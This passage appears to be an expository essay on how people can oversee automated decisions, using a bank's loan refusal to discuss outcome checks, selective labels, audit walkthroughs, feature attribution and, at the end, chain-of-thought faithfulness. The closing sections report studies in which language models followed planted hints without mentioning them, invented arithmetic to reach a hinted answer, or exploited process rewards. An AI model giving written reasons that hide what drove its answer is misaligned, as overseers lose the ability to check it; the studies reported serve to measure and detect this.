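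Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not enable verification. The human-AI team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in only three of these 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five results where the explanation did enable verification, the team outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations enabled verification. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a later experiment, is consistent with the pattern, as it found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI and led people to miss errors.

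Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, think the claim is too strong. Let X stand for the facts of a case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for an explanation computed from the two. If R is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with given information, then R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). The explanation adds nothing for this decision-maker because it contains only what was already in the facts and the prediction. Real people miss some of what the facts contain, and an explanation can help them find it without verifying any answer. Even a general notice that the model is unreliable may help by leading people to rely more on their own knowledge.

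Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights can't help people verify an answer, so at least some of the benefit must have come from something else. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Fok and Weld's claim still holds in a narrower but important form: an explanation may improve decisions on average without giving the reviewer any way to establish that a particular answer is right.

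Loans are a hard case for them too, because they class loan evaluation as a task of judgement, for which there may be no answer that one person can demonstrate to another. Learning that the bank caused the missed payment gives the employee good reason to reopen the case, but not to conclude that the applicant would have repaid.

### What an outcome check needs, and what it can establish

To be useful, a reference must be independent of the system, arrive while someone can still act on it, and exist for the cases that matter. A biopsy result does well on the last two conditions for patients who have a biopsy. A bank takes much longer to learn whether a five-year loan will be repaid, and it may have replaced the model by then.

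A reference can also measure the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses tools that estimate how dangerous an arrested person would be if released. Developers build these tools on records of later arrests and convictions, but people who behave the same way may be more or less likely to be arrested depending on where they live. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would pass its outcome check and could still be wrong about who is dangerous.

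If the reference is sound, outcome checks can support conclusions about decisions that nobody has looked at. Suppose an auditor draws 300 decisions at random, compares each with the reference and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when p is 0.0099. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives nearly the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size. The auditor would need about 3,000 decisions without an error to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

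Readers can easily infer too much from a sample in which the auditor found no errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, on the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see "no events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the auditor's method catches only half of all wrong decisions, the upper limit on the error rate doubles to about 2 percent. If only 30 of the 300 decisions concern applicants under 25, the limit for that group is about 10 percent. The limit also applies only to the kind of decision the auditor sampled, so a sample of 300 correct approvals gives no limit for refusals.

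A different calculation applies when a reviewer flags decisions that look wrong. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer flags 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged decisions are wrong, or about 14 percent. The share is low because right decisions are so common, not because the reviewer is bad at the job. Even a small share of the right decisions outnumbers a large share of the wrong ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 percent.

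If each flag automatically reversed a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer would correct 160 errors and create 980, raising the total from 200 to 1,020. The flags are more useful for choosing which decisions to check further. Errors are seven times as common among flagged decisions as among all decisions, so a slow or costly reference, such as a further medical test, finds more errors per use there. The organisation should still sample the unflagged decisions, because they contain the 40 remaining errors and it cannot estimate the detection rate without finding some of them.

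### Decisions that leave no outcome

Selective labels arise in many settings besides the bank's refusals. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named the problem and uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, and the judge may have chosen whom to release partly for unrecorded reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that a defendant may also have to pay bail before he goes free, which further limits the outcomes a court can observe. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar problems in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial audits.

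D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. He wanted to compare a model with the company's loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record. A wrong approval also costs the lender money and appears in its accounts, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant and appears nowhere. A lender could therefore improve its visible results by refusing more people.

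Defenders of outcome checks have several replies, including "contraction", a method proposed by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses differences in leniency among decision-makers. For example, a bank might assign applications to its officers at random, with one officer approving 80 percent and another 60 percent. An analyst can take the lenient officer's approved loans and remove those the model rates as riskiest until 60 percent of that officer's applications remain. She can then compare defaults in this group with defaults among the strict officer's loans. The method doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, but it provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

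A randomised trial can show whether AI advice changes the number of wrong refusals, even if nobody knows the total. D'Amour explains this result, from Ben-Michael and colleagues, for trials in which only some officers see the AI's advice. Suppose each group handles 1,000 applications. The officers without AI approve 600 loans, of which 570 are repaid, and those with AI approve 650, of which 610 are repaid. Because the bank allocated the applications at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with AI must therefore have wrongly refused about 40 fewer people, though they also approved 10 more loans that ended in default.

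This works only for arrangements that have been used to make decisions. If a model has not yet decided alone, its performance doing so can only be narrowed to a range. Suppose officers refused some applicants whom the model would have approved, and these made up 10 percent of all applicants. They might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so with both kinds of error weighted equally, the gap between the model's error rate and the officers' could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also reaches only partial answers when the human decision-maker saw information missing from the data. For exact answers, it assumes that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A bank that refuses everyone with an estimated default risk above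 8 percent breaks the second condition, since nobody with an estimate of 11 percent gets a loan.

The bank could observe the missing outcomes by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. IBM Research (2021) proposes a way of choosing such cases that weighs the cost of the extra decisions against the value of what can be learned from them. If the German lender with 5,780 refusals had approved one in fifty of them at random, it would have had about 116 informative loans. Risking losses on those loans seems tolerable in consumer credit. Releasing defendants at random, or withholding a treatment to see who recovers without it, would be much harder to defend.

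De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with human experts' decisions, in cases where the experts decide consistently. This doesn't require denying anyone a loan or a treatment, but it loses much of the outcome check's appeal because the filled-in outcomes depend on human judgment. If all the loan officers share an unfounded suspicion of short credit histories, the filled-in outcomes will appear to confirm it.

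### Late checks, forbidden grounds and single cases

Even a perfect reference may arrive only after the harm is done. Recording an error accurately does little for the patient whom a system has already wrongly sent home. Konrad and colleagues would answer that regulators should demand evidence before release, monitor the system afterwards and fix in advance the error rate at which they withdraw it. These measures limit how many people a faulty system harms, but they cannot undo the harm to the first of them. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque systems compelling when the systems act alone, but not when a clinician weighs their output with other evidence. This again relies on the clinician to judge the output, and they cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

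A decision can also be right for a reason that the law or ordinary fairness forbids. If a bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnic origin, and she would in fact have defaulted, an outcome check counts the refusal as a success. *“Just” accuracy?* argues for this reason that accuracy is not enough when hospitals ration scarce resources, and that procedural fairness demands explanations. Defenders of opaque systems reply that outsiders can test for bias without opening the model, either by changing only the applicant's recorded origin to see whether the answer changes, or by comparing error rates between groups. The first test may miss a postcode that stands in for origin. The second requires knowing how many refused applicants in each group would have repaid, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

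The best-known warning of this kind comes from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because the hospital records showed fewer deaths among them, a result of the intensive care doctors had given them. Checking the rating against those records would have confirmed it, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed less care would have endangered patients with asthma. London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, replies that even a simple system would have learned the true risk from fuller data on treatment. He is probably right, but someone first has to suspect that treatment data are missing, and examining how asthma affects the model's predictions is an obvious way to start.

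Finally, good overall results do not show that a particular decision is correct. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova note in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) that models with similar overall performance often differ markedly in their predictions for individuals. Two models that each get 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong can disagree about up to 10 percent of applicants. For those applicants, the decision depends on which model the bank bought, and the equal error rates give the bank no reason to prefer either.

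Fok and Weld would reply that the outcome of one case is a poor standard. They imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes no sense to call reliance on the AI appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, so they would judge the reviewer's strategy by whether he followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what he could know.

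Checking outcomes is a sensible way to assess a reviewer, but it offers little to the woman the bank refused. Even if she had received the loan and repaid it, that would not have shown that the bank had made a mistake. Someone has to look at her application to find out whether the bank handled it properly.

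## The view that people must be able to check the process

When the right answer is unknown, not yet available or disputed, the procedure may be the only thing anyone can check. A bank that refuses a loan will never see whether the applicant would have repaid it, but it can check how it handled the application on the day it writes the refusal letter. Sometimes no right answer exists apart from the procedure. If a school has more applicants than places and holds a lottery, no child is the correct winner, and the result is fair only if the draw was fair.

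*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* notes that the law similarly looks at whether the people in charge of a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and served the company's interest. Managers often defend judging employees by their process too. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report the managers' argument that judging employees by results they cannot control rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky.

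The bank also owes the applicant a fair procedure. Even if she would have defaulted, she can reasonably expect it to use her real income, apply the same limit to her as to others and answer her objections. People do seem to care about fair procedure. *High procedural fairness* reports that when employees consider a procedure fair, their support for a decision depends less on whether it favours them, and more than 40 other studies found the same pattern. But this is evidence about acceptance, and a bank with courteous staff and a good complaints form might win acceptance for refusals that are wrong.

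### A walkthrough of the refusal

Financial auditors often do a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin through a company's systems to the final records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. This description comes from *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The bank employee can trace the loan refusal in the same way.

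He starts with the origin of the data. He finds the mistyped income by comparing the payslip with the figure in the system. For the credit bureau's report, he needs to know how the bank received it and whether anything changed on the way. The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to investigate both points when a company gives them electronic information from an outside source. Tracing the data this way cannot establish that the source was right, because the record of the missed payment could reach the model unaltered and still be the bank's own mistake.

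Next he looks at the model version and the limit. He can find out from the log that the bank had withdrawn this version and that it applied the limit correctly. But he can't learn from this whether the limit is sensible or whether the current version is better than the old one.

The test report should identify the version tested, the data used and the pass mark. Someone checking it may discover that the bank tested a different version from the one it used, or left out applicants under 25. But a passed test only shows how the system performed across a group, often just approved borrowers, so it does not establish that one applicant's estimate is right.

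Suppose the bank also lets branch managers lend above the limit to customers with enough savings. The employee could use the register of exceptions to spot a manager who keeps making them for his friends. To find customers who qualified but whom nobody considered, the employee would have to search the refused applications. Approvals are weaker evidence because a signature, like the employee's click, shows only that somebody approved, though a missing signature on the model's release is a real fault.

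All these checks depend on the log. One common protection gives each entry a checksum, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous code. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to recalculate all the later codes, and a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere would still expose the change. Deadlines also help. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* argues that making auditors complete their files sooner leaves less time for improper alterations. But an intact log can still contain a false entry, such as an income that was wrong when someone typed it, or omit a decision altogether. To find missing decisions, the employee would have to start with records outside the log, such as the bank's refusal letters, and look for an entry to match each one.

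### Four kinds of audit test

How much people can rely on such a walkthrough depends on how they examined each item. The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control (a step a company takes to prevent or detect errors) by how much evidence they produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance.

An auditor can check in four ways whether an employee is carrying out a control that requires him to compare every typed income with the payslip. She can ask him, and he will probably say yes, but he may be mistaken or protecting himself, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. She can watch him for a morning, but she learns only about that morning, and people may work differently when watched. She can inspect 50 old files for his initials beside the income. This covers months when nobody was watching,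 but the initials prove only that he initialled the files. She can also compare the incomes in the same 50 files with the payslips herself. If she finds three mismatches in files that he initialled, she knows the control failed in those cases.

At each stage the auditor takes less on trust. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when auditors obtain it directly, when it comes from independent rather than internal sources, and when it consists of original documents rather than copies. It also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, inspecting 500 sets of initials would not provide the evidence that a comparison with a payslip would.

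Reperformance repeats the prescribed procedure, so it also repeats any mistake in that procedure. If the auditor runs the same version of the model on the same figures and gets 11 percent again, she has confirmed that the log is accurate, but the estimate may still be wrong.

The PCAOB also distinguishes a control's design from its operation. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control could prevent or detect errors if competent people with the necessary authority performed it as prescribed. To test its operation, she checks whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority. This distinction helps in judging human oversight. An employee who sees only the word "refuse" could confirm every refusal on time and keep perfect records, but the control would be badly designed because nothing on his screen would let him catch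 an error.

The PCAOB judges a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, so a weakness can be serious before it has done any damage. A lender that adopted this principle could give the employee the payslips without waiting for evidence of wrong refusals, which may never come. Under the standard, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations, but it takes more evidence to conclude that a control works than that it doesn't.

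### Auditing an AI system

Auditors of AI have fewer established standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decisions understandable to people. Both help an auditor, but neither is strictly necessary. An auditor can assess a system that nobody can fully explain if the data are traceable and the documents and logs are in order.

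Logs of searches, for example, can expose misuse even to people who don't understand how the model works. In 2019 Buenos Aires connected its street cameras to a facial-recognition system for finding fugitives. A lawsuit revealed that the police had improperly searched for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and at least 140 people were wrongly stopped or arrested. Comparing a list of searches with a list of fugitives can reveal such misuse, but according to Verma and colleagues, the city's system lacked adequate logging and oversight.

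A fault in the rule itself is harder to find. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used simple rules based on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to help decide whose grants to investigate. A reviewer could have opened any file, found all three facts correct and confirmed that DUO had applied the rules properly. DUO gave the data and documentation to external auditors, who found that the rules indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

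Verma and colleagues recommend combining two kinds of audit. A narrow audit studies the system's outputs for different inputs, which outsiders can often do without the developer's permission. A broad audit examines how the organisation builds and governs the system, and requires its cooperation. The records for a broad audit are often poor because many developers regard documentation as slow and optional.

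Even good records about governance may not help an individual. The ICO distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations for six subjects: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. For data, a process-based explanation covers how the organisation collected its training data and assessed their quality, while an outcome-based explanation covers the data it used about the particular person. The bank could give the applicant a faultless process-based explanation, and she would never learn that it had her income wrong. A process check, as the working scale uses the term, needs both the general records and the details of the case.

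### Accountability for process or outcome

Reviewers may also work differently if they expect someone to check their process. Psychologists study this as accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

Many experiments compare people who expect to explain how they reached a judgement with people who expect to be evaluated on the result. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) told the first group they would be interviewed about their process, and offered the second group bonuses for good results, measured against a statistical model's predictions. Patil and colleagues report that accountability for process produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happened closer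 to 70 percent of the time. In other experiments, it led people to search for information more thoroughly and made them less likely to stick with a failing investment because of what they had already spent.

The benefit depends on the task. de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Accountability for process improved judgement in relatively simple tasks, where each cue can be weighed separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the cues have to be considered together. Lending probably has elements of both. The employee can check an income against a payslip on its own, but a change of address may mean one thing for a new graduate and another for someone who has just lost a job. The later *Justifying the judgment process affects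 neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit.

There is also reason to doubt that the positive results apply to a bank. In most of the experiments, people who had to justify their process did not know which process the evaluator would approve of, so they looked for one they could defend to anyone. Employees in real organisations usually know which process their superiors want to see, and Patil and colleagues warn that employees may simply conform to it, even if it is a bad one. The researchers also suspect that the promise of an interview made participants feel respected in a way that a bonus did not, which might explain some of the difference.

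Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both reviews, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know, before deciding, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, do not know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

This is awkward for process checks, which need written requirements. If the bank gives the employee a form with seven boxes, he knows exactly what will satisfy his manager. The bank could keep the form but also tell him that each week he must explain one randomly chosen refusal to an experienced colleague whose opinion of the case he doesn't know. None of these experiments tested that arrangement with loan officers.

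### Right answers from wrong steps

Research on AI and mathematics has measured how often a right answer comes from a faulty process. Developers can train a model with outcome feedback, which depends only on its final answer, or with process feedback on each step of its written solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on problems for schoolchildren. A model trained on final answers got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions step by step got 22.3 percent wrong, so their final answers were about equally accurate.

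The two models differed in their steps. Human raters examined 200 correct answers from each model and found at least one faulty step in 19.8 percent of those from the model trained on final answers, compared with 11.4 percent for the other model. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

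The raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure is an average; it would be 7.9 percent counting only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7 percent counting errors that either rater saw. Checking a process is evidently not mechanical even when, as here, the problems are for schoolchildren and every step is written out.

Uesato and colleagues reduced the share of correct answers that contained faulty steps to 3.4 percent by training a model on human solutions and then using a second model, called a reward model, to score its solutions. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human labels for the steps in 85 percent of cases and with the labels it was trained on in only 77 percent, probably because recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics,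 where a wrong step usually spoils the result. Faulty reasoning is much more likely to produce the right answer by accident in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

A larger study at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a reward model to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, while a reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8 percent. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process feedback also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues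 saw little difference in final answers because they had far fewer step labels.

Later results have been more mixed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports trying an AI judge that gave partial credit for steps, then abandoning it because simply rewarding the right answer worked better. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), models had to find the first wrong step in a solution. A model trained with large-scale process feedback did best, and one trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly. Step labels are thus most useful for locating an error, provided that the labels are good.

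Rewarding steps alone has its own dangers. In experiments with a very small model, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that this approach often produced solutions whose steps looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. Rewarding only the answer led to arithmetic errors and faulty derivations, and combining the two rewards produced the fewest catastrophic errors. An overview of the field, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a model trained to grade steps is itself opaque and can be gamed, and instead uses fixed checks run by a program.

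All of this is about training models, so it does not show how well a bank's staff check files. But it does give a reason not to assume that a right result came from a sound process, or that a series of acceptable steps led to a sound decision. Each item in the employee's walkthrough might pass even though the application as a whole makes no sense, perhaps because the payslip and the credit report belong to two people with the same name.

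### Paperwork and complete logs

Critics say process checks reward paperwork. Employees follow the accepted procedure and, when things go badly, say they did everything best practice required. Organisations can do the same. For example, a bank that knows its auditors look for signatures will produce them. Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

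This objection is strong against inspecting initials but weaker against reperformance, because signing the file without comparing the documents doesn't make the typed income match the payslip. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. A bank could similarly plant a different fault each month. These measures catch people who only pretend to follow the procedure, but they don't help when the procedure itself is bad and everyone follows it, as at DUO.

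The other objection is that even a complete record of a neural network's operation does not explain its decision. The network repeatedly multiplies the applicant's data by numbers it learned in training, called weights, and combines the results. A network with a million weights performs roughly a million multiplications for each application. A person who checked one every second without a break would need more than eleven days, and would learn only whether the arithmetic was correct.

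Defenders can answer that people keep the log for a different purpose, to establish which model ran on which figures. Without it, an explanation might describe some other calculation. A system can be auditable without being explainable when the questions are about the version, the data or the limit. But the walkthrough cannot show whether the model's 11 percent was justified, or whether the woman was refused because she had moved house.

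## The view that people must be able to reconstruct the reasoning

If the bank did refuse the woman because she had moved house, she can reply that she moved to be nearer her job, or that the bank has the wrong date. If she knows only that the bank followed its procedure and that its model is usually accurate, she has nothing specific to dispute. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, makes this argument for credit, insurance, jobs and housing. It argues that consumers who cannot see how a company reached a decision cannot spot a mistake or discrimination in it, let alone challenge it.

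Knowing the grounds also helps people other than the applicant. Suppose the missed payment decided the case, but it was a false entry created by a fault in the bank's payment system. An employee who overturns the refusal because the woman seems reliable helps her, but the false entry stays in her record and will count against her next application. Other customers may have the same false entry. An employee who knows that the missed payment decided the case can have the fault repaired and search for everyone it affected. Neither an outcome check nor a process check would necessarily lead him to the fault.

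This argument is strong when applied to single, disputed decisions. How much it requires depends on what "reconstruct" means, and people use the word for three quite different things.

### Repetition, causes and justification

Repeating the model's computation is a form of reperformance. An employee who does this and gets 11 percent again still doesn't know which facts raised the estimate, and he can't give the woman a reason for the refusal.

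Finding the causes of a decision means identifying which facts in the application changed the outcome. Suppose the system records, with every decision, what the estimate would have been without each fact, and the record shows that the applicant's move took the estimate over the limit. The employee then knows the cause even if the bank has deleted that version of the model and nobody can repeat the computation. But he may have no justification for the decision. If the applicant moved to be nearer her job, perhaps nobody at the bank can explain why that should make her less likely to repay.

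To justify a decision is to give reasons that would make it right, whether or not the system used them. Suppose the loan instalments and the woman's rent would together take more of her income than the bank's lending policy allows. The employee can give that in the letter as a legitimate reason to refuse. But if the model never received her rent, the rent cannot have caused the refusal, and citing it does not help anyone reconstruct how the model got from her data to 11 percent.

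Step 3 of the working scale concerns causes, so to reach it a reviewer must predict what would happen if a ground for the decision changed. Repetition helps with this test, because someone who can rerun the model can also run it with one fact altered. Even a good justification does not pass the test.

Independent re-decision is different from all of these. Someone seeking a justification starts from the refusal and looks for reasons to support it, whereas a colleague who reads the application afresh may approve the loan. Her decision may well be better than the model's. But if she approves, she has not found out why the model refused, and the next applicant who has just moved will face the same problem. If she refuses for reasons of her own, the false missed payment remains uncorrected.

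When a person confirms the decision, the reconstruction also has to cover that person's part. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, the commenter Royce Priem points out that what a reviewer saw on the screen, and whether he could still intervene, cannot be recovered later unless the organisation records them at the time. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it is plainly right about the loan employee. If the bank records his click but not what his screen showed, nobody will know next year whether he saw the payslip or just the word "refuse".

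### Scorecards and learned models

The easiest system to reconstruct is a points-based scorecard. Suppose the bank awards points for four facts and refuses anyone with fewer than 60.

| Fact | Her points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 2,100 euros a month | 20 | 40 |
| Two years of credit history | 10 | 35 |
| One missed payment | 5 | 30 |
| Four months at current address | 10 | 20 |
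| Total | 45 | 125 |

The employee can repeat this computation on paper and see how any correction would change the result. Removing the wrongly recorded missed payment would raise the applicant's score by 25 points to 70, so the bank would approve the loan. If an income of 3,100 euros earns 30 points, correcting only the mistyped income would raise her score to 55, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

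Even with a scorecard, the applicant's "main reason" depends on whom the bank compares her with. Compared with a perfect applicant, she lost 25 points for her short credit history and 25 for the missed payment. Compared with a typical applicant, who might have 15 points for credit history and 30 for payments, she lost 5 for credit history and 25 for the missed payment. The scorecard also gives no justification for deducting ten points from someone who has lived at an address for four months.

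A learned classifier has no such list of points. It may combine facts in ways that nobody chose, so that the effect of one fact depends on the others. Feature attribution tries to recover something like a scorecard for a single case by dividing the estimate among the facts. Suppose the woman has recently moved and also changed jobs, and that the model would give these estimates for an applicant who was otherwise the same:

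| | Same job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | 5% | 6% |
| New address | 6% | 11% |

One widely used method, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If the move comes first, it raises the estimate from 5 to 6, and if it comes after the job change, it raises it from 6 to 11. Its share is therefore

½ × [(6 − 5) + (11 − 6)] = 3 percentage points.

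The new job also gets 3, and the two shares add up to the whole rise from 5 to 11. Each change is nearly harmless alone, and only the two together push the estimate past the 8 percent limit, but the employee might conclude from the shares that each did moderate harm. The attribution is arithmetically correct, but anyone who reads it as a list of points will predict the wrong result. Subtracting the move's 3 from 11 gives 8, while the model's estimate without the move is 6.

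Calculating the shares also raises practical difficulties. Someone has to choose the starting point, here the applicant with an estimate of 5 percent, and a different choice gives different shares. To "leave out" a fact, the software usually has to replace it with another applicant's value, so it may query the model about people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history. With 13 facts, there are 8,192 combinations to consider, so many tools estimate the shares from a sample.

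A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "if you had not moved, we would have approved the loan". The employee can check this by running the model with the old address, which gives 6 percent, so a counterfactual is much easier to test than an attribution. It is also easier for the bank to choose a counterfactual that suits it. "If you had not changed jobs" is equally true, and the bank could mention whichever change is less likely to bring a complaint. A counterfactual may also miss an error that did not decide the case. If correcting her income would only have lowered the estimate from 11 to 9 percent, neither explanation would lead her to the mistake.

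All of these tests require access to the model. The bank can give its employee that access, but the woman at home with the letter has to rely on the bank to tell her what the model would have done.

### The written reasoning of language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning does not make such methods unnecessary. If the bank gives one the file and asks for a recommendation, it can produce several paragraphs of reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before the word "refuse". This text reads like the grounds for the decision, but it is also an output of the model, and it can leave out whatever actually determined the recommendation.

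Many researchers nevertheless treat the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7 percent of the papers made a central claim that depended on the text reflecting the model's real reasoning. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

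The property these papers rely on is faithfulness. For Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if it names every factor that mattered causally and gives a true account of how those factors led to the decision. They divide this into four requirements, which are easy to apply to a loan:

- Causal relevance: each stated step matters to the conclusion. If someone can reverse the sentence about the missed payment and the model still recommends refusal, that sentence was idle.
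- Causal dependence: the conclusion really follows from the stated steps and not from something behind them, such as a manager's note in the file.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical factor, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three requirements. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly, yet they call all four jointly necessary. If the model reasoned badly, the employee needs an accurate account of that reasoning to overturn the refusal.

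To test faithfulness, experimenters usually introduce a known influence on a model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and when it pointed to wrong answers, their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

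Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The experimenters added a hint to the prompt that gave an answer, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues present these as overall rates, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes 25 percent as the low figure for some types of hint. Newer models have replaced these two models, so the percentages are of limited use now.

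In a related case, researchers examined a model's internal activity as it answered a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The written solution gave a cosine of 0.8 and used it to reach 4, but the internal activity showed that the model had got 0.8 by working backwards from the hint. A teacher marking the solution might notice that the arithmetic was invented, but would not see that it came from the hint.

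*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using six types of hint. Faithfulness varied widely between model families, so one model's record is a poor guide to another's. In every family, the models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. If that carries over to lending, a comment in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal would be among the influences least likely to appear in the written reasons.

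The measured rate also depended heavily on the method used to judge the text. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 percent when a language model judged whether the text acknowledged the hint, and 82.6 percent when an automated procedure did so using keyword patterns and other language models. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A bank that reads "83 percent faithful" in a supplier's brochure should therefore ask how the supplier decided what counts as an acknowledgement.

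It also matters which text the employee sees, because many of these models write a working text before a shorter answer for the user. *Lie to Me* found that the working text often acknowledged a hint that the final answer omitted. An employee who receives only the final answer may therefore miss a reason that the system had written down. The working text is not fully reliable either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study of models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early and then continue to generate reasoning that doesn't affect it.

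Barez and colleagues cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests may make models look worse than they are, and they accept that a text can leave things out and still be informative about what it does describe. A more basic limitation for a reviewer is that the experimenters know which cause to look for because they planted it, while the employee does not know what might be missing from the reasons in front of him. He also cannot tell from a general rate of 70 or 80 percent whether this particular text is faithful.

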